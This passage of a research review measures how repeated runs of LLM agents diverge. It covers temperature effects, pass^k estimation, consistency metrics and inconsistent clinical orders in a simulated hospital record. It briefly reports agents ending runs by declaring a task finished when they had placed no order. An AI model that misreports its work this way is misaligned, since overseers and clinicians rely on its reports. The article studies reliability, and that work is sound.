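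These scores understate how often individual results change, because newly failed tasks offset newly solved ones from run to run. With R2E-Gym at its usual temperature, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 (success in all five) of 15.5 percent, so for 37 percent of tasks, five runs would include both successes and failures. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the share was 27 percent.

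Temperature zero did not make the scores more stable. The standard deviation stayed the same or rose in all six comparisons, although estimates from ten runs are too rough to show that it increased. Greedy decoding delayed the first difference. The median divergence point moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B. But both later positions are near the start of a run, so numerical nondeterminism and changes in the environment could still affect the rest of it.

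Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's solve rate with nano-agent from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Greedy decoding also tends to produce repetitive text, which could trap an agent in a loop, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Devstral-2's solve rate barely changed, perhaps because its usual temperature of 0.2 is already close to greedy.

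### How small chances add up

A simple calculation shows why long tasks are vulnerable. Suppose two runs are in the same state and have a probability $d$ of choosing different actions at each decision. The probability that they part ways within $n$ decisions is

$$P = 1-(1-d)^n$$

If $d$ is 2 percent and the task has 50 decisions, $P$ is 64 percent. An agent with a 2 percent disagreement rate is very steady, picking its most probable action about 99 percent of the time. Two runs of the refund agent at $T=1$, where the action probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent, would differ on the first decision 49 percent of the time.

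The calculation leaves out two things. First, runs that diverge can rejoin. One run may look up a customer by email address and another by order number, and both may find the same record. Their contexts still differ, so their later probabilities will never match exactly, but for practical purposes they are doing the same thing. If diverged runs have a 10 percent chance of rejoining at each later decision, only about 17 percent of pairs are apart after 50 decisions.

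Second, disagreement is not spread evenly across decisions and tasks, so an operator cannot infer from the average disagreement rate how often whole runs will differ. If two decisions in every run have a disagreement rate of 50 percent and the other 48 have none, the average is 2 percent and 75 percent of pairs of runs diverge. If half of all tasks have a rate of 4 percent at every decision and the other half have none, the average is still 2 percent, but only 44 percent of pairs diverge.

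### Where the instability sits

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly measures instability at individual decisions. The researchers used a small model they had trained on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. They picked two decisions at random from a run of each of 32 tasks and drew 32 new responses from the model in each of the 64 states. In 41 states, all 32 responses produced the same action.

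Averaged over all 64 states, two responses to the same state gave different actions 14 percent of the time. In 41 states, all 32 responses gave the same action, so all of the disagreement came from the other 23, where the average was 39 percent. If every state had been equally unstable, only about five would have produced 32 matching actions. The 41 states may still not be perfectly stable, because an alternative action with a probability of 1 percent would be absent from 72 percent of 32-response samples. The proportions may be quite different for other agents, because this model was small, was very familiar with the tasks and received only the last two steps of its history.

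A different action doesn't necessarily change the outcome. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an agent that answers questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states from 70 tasks, the agent sampled alternative actions and then finished the task with greedy decoding, which removed most of the later randomness. In more than half of the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the final reward. In about 10 percent, the reward had a standard deviation above 0.4. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, this means that between 20 and 80 percent of the runs from each of those states succeeded, depending mainly on the one sampled action.

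Shen and colleagues found that the model tended to be least certain at the decisions that most affected the outcome. The ALFWorld study did not find this pattern. In states with more surprising responses, actions varied more (18 percent disagreement, compared with 10 percent), but the value of the outcome did not clearly vary more. This is weak evidence against a link between uncertainty and effect on the outcome, because the outcome test drew only eight responses per state, and in 47 of the 64 states all eight gave the same action.

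The unstable decision can also be the last one. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) studied AgentClinic, a benchmark in which a model acting as a doctor questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then gives a diagnosis. They kept each run fixed up to the diagnosis, then resampled the diagnosis ten times. For each model, they used ten runs of 20 cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

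| Model | Runs where all ten diagnoses got the same grade | Runs where three to seven of ten were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For the first three models, the same interview and test results often led to both right and wrong diagnoses. The choice of cases exaggerates this, since the researchers left out cases with predictable results. GPT-5.6-Terra's results also varied from run to run, but the interview almost always determined its diagnosis. The variation must therefore have come mostly from the questions it asked, the tests it ordered and the answers it received.

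In other tasks, runs tend to diverge early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that 60 percent of first divergences between tool-calling runs occurred within the first two steps. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of agents that place clinical orders, the median divergence was at the first action in three of four setups. If runs had a constant 2 percent chance of diverging at each of 50 decisions, only 6 percent of the pairs that diverged would do so in the first two. Shorter tasks would raise that figure, but early actions seem less stable than a constant rate assumes.

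After runs diverge early, the outcome can stay open for some time. Gill and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from a run's actions and observations so far, whether it would succeed. On simulated customer-service tasks, its confidence was high enough to stop 45 percent of runs early, and 84 percent of those predictions were right. The other runs finished without a confident prediction. On AgentClinic, its early predictions were close to chance, as one would expect if the last turn often decides the result.

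### A measure of drift between runs

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, proposed a single number for how far an agent's runs are likely to drift apart. Starting from a state $s$, two copies of the agent continue independently. At each step, a language model compares their actions and assigns a distance $d$ of 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. Recursive Semantic Divergence is the expected sum of these distances, with later steps counting for less:

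$$U(s,s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, d(a_t,a'_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the two copies' actions at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which Abichandani and colleagues set to 0.8. The score is zero if the copies always act equivalently, and it cannot exceed 5.

They prove three bounds, using $U$ for the score at the current state:

- The probability that the total discounted disagreement reaches a level $\delta$ is at most $U/\delta$. This is Markov's inequality, which says that a quantity that is never negative cannot often be far above its average.
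- The probability that the two copies contradict each other at the very next step is at most $U$. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the first term alone cannot exceed the total.
- If $U$ is below 1/4, one group of equivalent actions has a probability of at least $1-2U$ at the next step. Two actions from different groups have a distance of at least 0.5, so copies can choose from different groups at most $2U$ of the time. That is only possible if one group dominates.

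For example, if the score is 0.1, the copies contradict each other at the next step at most 10 percent of the time, and the agent chooses from one group of equivalent actions at least 80 percent of the time.

The second and third bounds concern only the next action, and the discount makes the score insensitive to late differences. Suppose two copies agree on everything for 20 steps and then, on the final step, always take contradictory actions, one paying a refund and the other refusing it. $U$ is only 0.012, so the score can be very low even when every pair of runs ends in opposite outcomes.

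The score can also be high when the difference is harmless, because it compares actions by position. If one run books a hotel and then a flight, and another books the flight first, the first two steps both count as contradictions and the disagreement adds up to 1.8, even though both runs end with the same bookings. When Abichandani and colleagues checked the language model that compares actions, it labeled all 695 sampled pairs of actions that used different tools as contradictions.

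The agents they tested scored far outside the range where the third bound applies. Even at temperature zero, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.672 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday tool use, and 0.873 on simulated airline customer service. They also trained a network to estimate the score from the conversation so far, then used its estimates as a reward to train the agent. This training cut the measured score on ToolSandbox to 0.317 but left the airline score almost unchanged at 0.875. The bounds hold for the true score, not for the network's estimates, whose errors can build up over steps.

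An agent can behave consistently and still fail. On one airline task, the training reduced the variation between runs, but average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 because the agent failed more often.

### When a difference fades and when it grows

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, isolated the effect of a changed token more cleanly than the Django example does. They had five agents, all running on the same small model with greedy decoding, discuss health-care financing for 20 rounds and then choose one of three policies as a committee. Without any intervention, every replay they checked was identical. They then slightly altered the model's internal values as it wrote a token they had selected, and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials where the model's top choices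 for the selected token were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the model had a clear favorite.

The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only four showed a later change in an agent's preferences or in the decision, and three ended with a different policy. Since nothing else in the system was random, the nudge must have caused those three policy changes. The researchers selected the 15 cases, so the one-in-five rate may not hold elsewhere. The committee also had no tools, which removes one of the main ways for a difference to grow.

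A difference between runs tends to fade when several routes lead to the same information, or when later steps don't depend on it. Gill and colleagues reran the AgentClinic cases that had produced mixed results, this time without letting the models order any tests. Depending on the model, 62 to 83 percent of these cases showed no confirmed drop in success. In those cases, a run that orders a blood test and one that orders a scan may well have the same chance of a correct diagnosis, because the model relies mainly on information it already has.

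Differences grow when the agent builds on them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes one form of this, self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Removing older turns from the context improved performance, but this only works for tasks that don't need the removed information. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning also occurs in larger models, but letting a model reason before it answers removes the effect.

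A growing difference between runs can be hard to notice at first. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning and compared the agent's steps before and after. The first action usually stayed the same, but from the second step on, the agent's reasoning differed more than it did when only the layout changed. These differences came from the input, not sampling, but the result matters for monitoring because two runs that start with the same tool call may already be diverging.

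An agent can sometimes undo a mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. A coding agent that has broken a file can then start again from the intact version. This works only if the environment can be restored, which is easy for files in a test folder but impossible for an email that a customer has already read.

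Irreversible actions are the extreme case, because a run that takes one can't fully rejoin a run that doesn't. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order, it can detect the mismatched name and look up the right one. If it pays the wrong customer, it may detect the same mistake one step later and then reason exactly as a correct run would, but the company may never get the money back.

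## How much do repeated runs differ, and what does temperature change?

An agent that attempts the same short task ten times typically uses two to four different sequences of tool calls. On many tasks, some runs succeed and others fail. Lowering the temperature to zero reduces the number of different sequences on short tasks but rarely makes runs of long tasks repeatable. In agent studies, its effect on the average success rate ranges from a gain of nine percentage points to a loss of fifteen, depending on the model.

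### Same tools, different arguments

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Abel Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a colleague's address and emailing her about a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation between runs came from the models.

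Yagubyan compared pairs of runs in two ways. Tool-sequence similarity counts the changes needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from one. If one run checks the calendar, looks up a contact and sends an email, and another skips the contact, the similarity is 0.67 because the lists differ by one change and the longer one has three tools. Argument consistency is the share of arguments that match when the two runs are lined up step by step. On average, tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency was 0.69.

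The agents therefore seem to follow a fairly stable procedure but vary in details such as search terms and date formats. But part of the gap comes from how Yagubyan measured it. If two runs call different tools at the same step, they score zero for argument consistency at that step, and one extra call early in a run misaligns every later step with the other run.

Tool-sequence similarity ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. The wording of the task affected argument consistency more than the choice of model did. Vague requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call" had an argument consistency of 0.52, compared with 0.72 for other requests. The agents' closing messages were identical less than 5 percent of the time, so a test that requires identical final text will usually fail even when the agent takes the same actions.

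The tasks were short, and even the hard ones averaged only three tool calls, which helps explain why these runs tended to diverge so early.

Where the similarity between tool sequences was at least 0.90, 90 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61 percent elsewhere. Argument consistency had no clear relation to correctness, and Yagubyan calls differences in arguments benign. That is plausible for search terms, but the grading checked only selected arguments, and it is a problem if two runs refund the same customer different amounts, even if both call the right tool.

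### Consistency and correctness

Hard tasks may make an agent both less consistent and less accurate, in which case inconsistency would not itself be a sign of error. Mehta (2026) examined this in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, using 8,000 runs. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent could search for titles, retrieve an article or submit an answer.

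In the table, a question is consistent for a model if the ten runs produced at most two distinct action sequences, and inconsistent if they produced at least four.

| Model | Correct overall | Action sequences per ten runs | Correct, consistent questions | Correct, inconsistent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
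| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |

To control for difficulty, Mehta rated each question by the average success of all four models and compared questions of similar difficulty. Among the 132 easy questions, the gap between consistent and inconsistent ones shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. Difficulty therefore explains much but not all of the link. The control may remove too much of the link, because each model's own results count toward the difficulty ratings.

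Agents that behaved consistently on hard questions were usually wrong. The automatic grader marked 52 of the 61 consistent cases wrong. About 30 percent of those 52 were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul", but more than half of the 61 cases were still wrong.

Mehta also ran each of the four models five times on 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The number of steps varied least from run to run for Claude, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. The order was the same on HotpotQA, which suggests that consistency depends partly on the model.

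### Why one success rate is not enough

Two agents can both average a 60 percent success rate even if one solves the same 60 percent of tasks on every run and the other has a 60 percent chance of solving each task.

| How the agent reaches 60% | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% |
| Always solves 40%, solves another 40% half the time, never solves the rest | 80% | 40% |
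| Solves every task in 60% of runs | 99.9% | 1.7% |

Real agents tend to fall between the extremes. Mehta cites results from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where GPT-4o succeeded in 60 percent of single runs but had only a 25 percent chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task (pass^8).

To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run the agent $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and calculate

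$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The estimate of pass^$k$ is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. Suppose the refund agent handles a case correctly in eight of ten runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, 56 avoid both failures, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22 percent.

Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power, which gives 33 percent here, overestimates pass^5 on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut is equivalent to drawing five runs with replacement, so one successful run can count several times. If an agent's true success rate is 80 percent, its true pass^5 is 33 percent. Over many sets of ten runs, the formula above averages 33 percent, while the shortcut averages 41 percent.

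Even the correct formula gives a very imprecise estimate for a single task. If the true success rate is 80 percent, ten runs could easily include seven successes, which gives an estimate of 8 percent, or ten successes, which gives 100 percent. The estimate's standard deviation is 29 percentage points. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, but pass^k has to be calculated for each task before averaging, because applying the formula to the overall success rate treats all tasks as equally difficult.

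Milletarì and Kundu used these measures to compare a Qwen model before and after further training on simulated business tasks. Average success rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in the five areas they tested. Pass@20 hardly changed, while the estimates of pass^k rose, so the training seems mainly to have made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. However, of the 104 banking tasks, the success rate rose on 69 and fell on 28.

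### Princeton's reliability measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of twelve measures in four groups, modeled on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How closely repeated runs agree in outcome, in the mix and order of actions, and in cost and time |
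| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because a good average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

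For a task with observed success rate $\hat{p}$, outcome consistency is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. Over five runs, an agent that always gets the same result scores 1, even if it fails every time. A four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. Five runs also tend to overstate an unstable agent's consistency. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 but will average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and chance often makes the split more lopsided than three to two.

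An earlier version of the formula had a more serious fault. It overestimated the variation between runs, so any task whose runs did not all have the same result scored zero. After four readers noticed the mistake, Rabanser and colleagues corrected the published results. Outcome-consistency figures from the original preprint are therefore unreliable.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling problems, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to solve a problem. Repeated runs of the same agent tended to use a similar mix of actions but in different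 orders.

Two features of the study complicate the comparison with accuracy. Models ran at temperature zero where possible, but reasoning models ran at their default settings, so differences between older and newer models may partly reflect the switch from greedy decoding to sampling. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and most agents already score above 0.9 on it, which leaves that third little room to improve.

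The group publishes current results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026, the highest-ranked agent had a reliability score of 0.87 and an accuracy of 74.6 percent. The most accurate agent, at 80.0 percent, ranked third. The least accurate, at 16.7 percent, had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, mostly because it usually failed. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the results don't yet cover GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

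Accuracy can improve much more than consistency, as it did between two OpenAI models on the τ-bench tasks. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.795, while its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5 percent and 0.829. Overall reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89, mostly because predictability improved.

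The small difference in outcome consistency between the two models may be noise. If 20 of the 26 tasks gave the same result in all five runs, four split four to one and two split three to two, the average consistency would be 0.83. The standard error would be about 0.06, which is larger than the difference between the models.

### Why computer-use agents fail on tasks they can solve

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied why agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing are inconsistent. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36 percent in all ten. On about 42 percent of the tasks, then, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

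The researchers name three causes: randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions, and plans that change from run to run. They tested each by intervening on it. The table gives pass^3, the percentage of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
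| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Clearer instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |
| Retries with specific feedback | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

Clearer instructions helped all three models. An ambiguous request has several reasonable interpretations, and the agent may choose a different one each time. However, the researchers used the grading script to help write the clarifications, so the agents also learned more about the grading criteria. GPT-5's success rate in single runs also rose from 57.6 to 68.1 percent, so the gains were not only in consistency.

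Plans drawn from earlier runs improved results for GPT-5 and Kimi but worsened them for Claude. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this is because Claude often worked by running code, whose effects did not appear in the screenshots their system used to write the feedback. The method also required knowing which earlier runs had succeeded, and an operator often doesn't have that information.

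Feedback after a failure produced the largest gains, but each "run" with feedback could include up to five retries. Retrying suits a task such as formatting a spreadsheet, but it is much less useful if the failed attempt has already sent an email.

### What temperature changes

Temperature can change how much results vary without changing average success. Suppose the refund agent handles two kinds of case in equal numbers. The right action has a probability of 60 percent in the first kind and 40 percent in the second, where a single wrong action has the remaining 60 percent. At a temperature of 1, the agent gets half of all cases right on average, and results for both kinds vary from run to run. With greedy decoding and no numerical differences between runs, it always gets the first kind right and the second kind wrong, so it still gets half of all cases right but its results no longer vary.

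Mehta's comparison of three temperatures fits this pattern. Each model attempted 20 questions five times at each temperature. The table gives accuracy, then the average number of distinct action sequences in five runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85%, 1.0 | 87%, 1.6 | 85%, 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85%, 1.4 | 87%, 1.5 | 87%, 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82%, 2.3 | 83%, 2.1 | 82%, 3.3 |
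| Gemini 3 Pro | 75%, 1.0 | 76%, 2.0 | 75%, 2.2 |

At temperature zero, Claude and Gemini took the same actions in all five runs of every question, while Llama still averaged more than two different action sequences per question. Accuracy stayed within two points for every model, but with only 20 questions, the test could easily miss a change of several points. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose nine points at temperature zero.

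Some temperature settings may not have taken effect. At first, Gemini 3 Pro gave identical action sequences in more than 99 percent of runs at a temperature of 0.7, because the service did not apply the setting unless the request also set top-p below 1. GPT-5's results barely changed with temperature, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues say the model's interface requires a temperature of 1. Mehta's GPT-5 runs may therefore all have used the same temperature.

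In longer tasks, numerical differences and changes in the environment have more chances to affect the outcome. In the coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, temperature zero never reduced the variation in scores, and it lowered one model's average success by up to 15 points.

In the strictest test, on OSWorld, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels, which remove numerical differences caused by other requests. The baseline used a temperature of 0.7.

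| Model | Single-run success: sampling | Single-run success: deterministic | pass^3: sampling | pass^3: deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 29.3% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 25.9% | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 29.0% | 15.2% | 20.5% |

Deterministic decoding made two agents more reliable and one less reliable, but runs of the same task still differed. For all three models, pass^3 remained 8 to 13 points below the single-run success rate, whereas the two would have been equal if all runs of a task had been identical. The remaining variation probably came from the desktop. For example, a window that opens half a second late changes the screenshot the model receives.

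Having the agents also follow a fixed written plan did not solve the problem. Qwen returned to about its original reliability, and OpenCUA did slightly better than with deterministic decoding alone. UI-TARS lost most of its gain in pass^3, which fell back to 16.9 percent.

Most other comparisons concern average success. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two unnamed models on agent tasks at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. One did best at around 0.85 to 1.0 and the other at 0.55. The second model was less sensitive to temperature, perhaps because its top-p and top-k settings had already removed the unlikely tokens. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of 1,000 tool-use tasks, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 75.5 percent at temperature zero and 75.6 percent with sampling, but sampling reduced the number of runs that got stuck repeating themselves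 from 34 to 22.

Results for recent open models outside agent tasks are similar. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 factual questions. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for each of four models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) also found Gemma 4 almost insensitive to temperature on mechanical engineering problems, but the smaller ministral-3's score fell from 54 percent at temperature 0 to 42 percent at temperature 1.

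No single temperature suits every model, and the effect of temperature on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another. Varying the temperature between attempts doesn't seem to help much. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) calculated the best possible mix of temperatures for solving a question at least once in several samples. The gain was usually modest compared with using a single temperature suited to the number of samples.

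### How many runs does a comparison need?

Mehta estimated how often a single run per question would rank the four models wrongly by repeatedly drawing one of the ten runs for each question and model, then comparing the resulting ranking with the ranking from all the runs. The two rankings differed 29.3 percent of the time. Claude's average score was only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5's, and Llama's was only 1.5 points higher than Gemini's, so a little luck could reverse the order within either pair.

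The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference and the variation between runs. A standard formula for comparing two averages is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of complete benchmark runs needed for each agent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores between runs, and $\delta$ is the true difference between the agents. The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, the formula gives nine runs for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference, matching what Bjarnason and colleagues calculated for their 500 coding tasks.

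Smaller benchmarks need many more runs to detect the same difference. If each of the 26 tasks in Princeton's version of τ-bench varied as much between runs as the coding tasks, the benchmark score would have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. Detecting a two-point difference between agents would then take 170 runs of each, while a ten-point difference would take seven.

These calculations concern which agent is better on a fixed set of tasks. An operator usually wants to know which will be better on future tasks, and for that, extra runs can't replace extra tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty in a hierarchical model. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

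$$\text{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{MN}$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's true success probability on a task, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of that probability across tasks. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

Suppose an agent's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer tests it on 20 tasks. One run per task gives a standard error of 11.2 percentage points. Five runs per task reduce it to 7.6 points and twenty to 6.8, but no number of runs would bring it below 6.5. If the developer instead ran 400 different tasks once each, the same total as twenty runs of 20 tasks, the standard error would be 2.5 points. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports a similar pattern, with uncertainty falling over the first five attempts at each task and then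 leveling off.

A common mistake is to count every run as a separate task. In a simulated example with 20 tasks run 20 times each, Milletarì and Kundu found that this gives a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3. A developer could then be confident in an improvement that might disappear on new tasks.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, alongside accuracy. In the notation above, it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

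$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}$$

An agent that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks has an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1, and an agent with a 60 percent chance of solving each task has an ICC of 0. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, depending on the model, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require several documents.

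The ICC also indicates how much a developer learns by repeating tasks. At an ICC of 0.30, ten runs of one task provide about as much information about the agent's average ability as single runs of 2.7 different tasks. At an ICC of 0.77, that number falls to 1.3.

The ICC depends on the benchmark as well as the agent. Adding both trivial and impossible tasks raises it without any change in the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues argue that when developers replace a component of an agent, they should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. That rule is too strict, because an agent can have a low ICC and still be reliable. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time on every task has an ICC of 0, but its pass^8 is 66 percent, compared with 60 percent for an agent that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks and has a perfect ICC.

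## Do the differences reach actions that matter?

In some settings, the differences do reach actions that matter. Small models working in a simulated hospital record placed different orders for the same patient on different runs. GPT-5.5 ran a simulated online business through the same year five times, going bankrupt twice and making large profits the other three times. Other harmful actions are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size, but an agent with many users has many chances to take them.

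### Different orders for the same patient

*Same Patient, Different Order* compares a clinical agent's actions, as well as its scores, across repeated runs of the same task. The researchers used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads a patient's record and writes to it, for example to record a blood pressure, refer the patient to a surgeon or prescribe magnesium. They tested two small open models, both quantized to four bits, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. Each model attempted 50 tasks five times at each temperature, for a total of 1,000 runs.

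The table's first column of numbers gives the number of tasks on which the agent placed an order in at least one of its five runs. The other columns give the number of those tasks that showed each kind of difference. "Content" means the code, recorded value, drug or dose.

| Model and temperature | Tasks with an order | Any difference in orders | No order on some runs | Different content | Verdict changed |
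|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 | 43 | 26 | 28 | 21 |

Part of Llama's rise from 11 to 43 comes from tasks on which it had placed no orders at the lower temperature. On the 20 tasks where it ordered at both temperatures, its orders differed between runs on 10 tasks at 0.05 and on all 20 at 0.7. These counts would also rise with more runs, since a task is counted if even one run differs. The rate at which two runs of the same task disagree is a fairer figure for comparison with other studies. It rose with temperature from 33 to 78 percent for Llama and from 8 to 29 percent for Qwen.

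Some of the differences in content were serious. In one task, Llama had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers. Another entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number, and a third entered 77 there. A diastolic pressure of 118 would suggest severe hypertension in a patient whose reading was normal. In a magnesium task, one run prescribed a gram of the drug and another recorded a measurement. Across the 28 tasks, runs differed in codes on 23, recorded values on 18, drugs on five and doses on three.

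Missing orders were hard to notice. On the 26 tasks where Llama ordered only some of the time, 72 runs placed no order, and in 61 of those the agent ended by declaring that it had finished. Some of these runs may have been right not to order, because three of the five task types call for an order only if a lab result is low or out of date. The study does not separate orders that were wrongly missing from orders that were wrongly placed.

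Other orders went to the wrong address on the record server. When the researchers sent an identical request to both addresses the agents had used, the server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. The agents could not detect this during the test because MedAgentBench doesn't carry out their orders but reports success for any request with readable contents.

The benchmark's pass-or-fail verdict hid many of these differences because it gives every kind of failure the same score. An agent fails whether it omits a referral or enters a wrong value in the record. On 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at the higher temperature, the orders differed but all five runs failed. Across both models and temperatures, 38 tasks had different orders but an unchanged verdict. The agent failed every run on 36 of them. On the other two it passed every run, and the orders differed only in the label beside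 an identical procedure code. The study therefore found no agent that reliably passed while ordering different things. The verdict concealed inconsistent failure, which still matters to a hospital because a missing referral and a false blood pressure need different safeguards.

The rates should not be carried over to other agents. Both models were small and heavily quantized, and they passed only 18 to 31 percent of runs. The agents also had to write their web requests by hand, which led to many of the errors. GPT-4.1 passed 91 percent of tasks in a later version of MedAgentBench that provides proper tools. Quantization alone does not explain the results, because Qwen's orders still differed on the same ten tasks at eight bits. At that precision, Qwen no longer used the wrong address, but it omitted orders more often. The researchers accept that a frontier model might show none of these problems.

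### When a different argument is harmless

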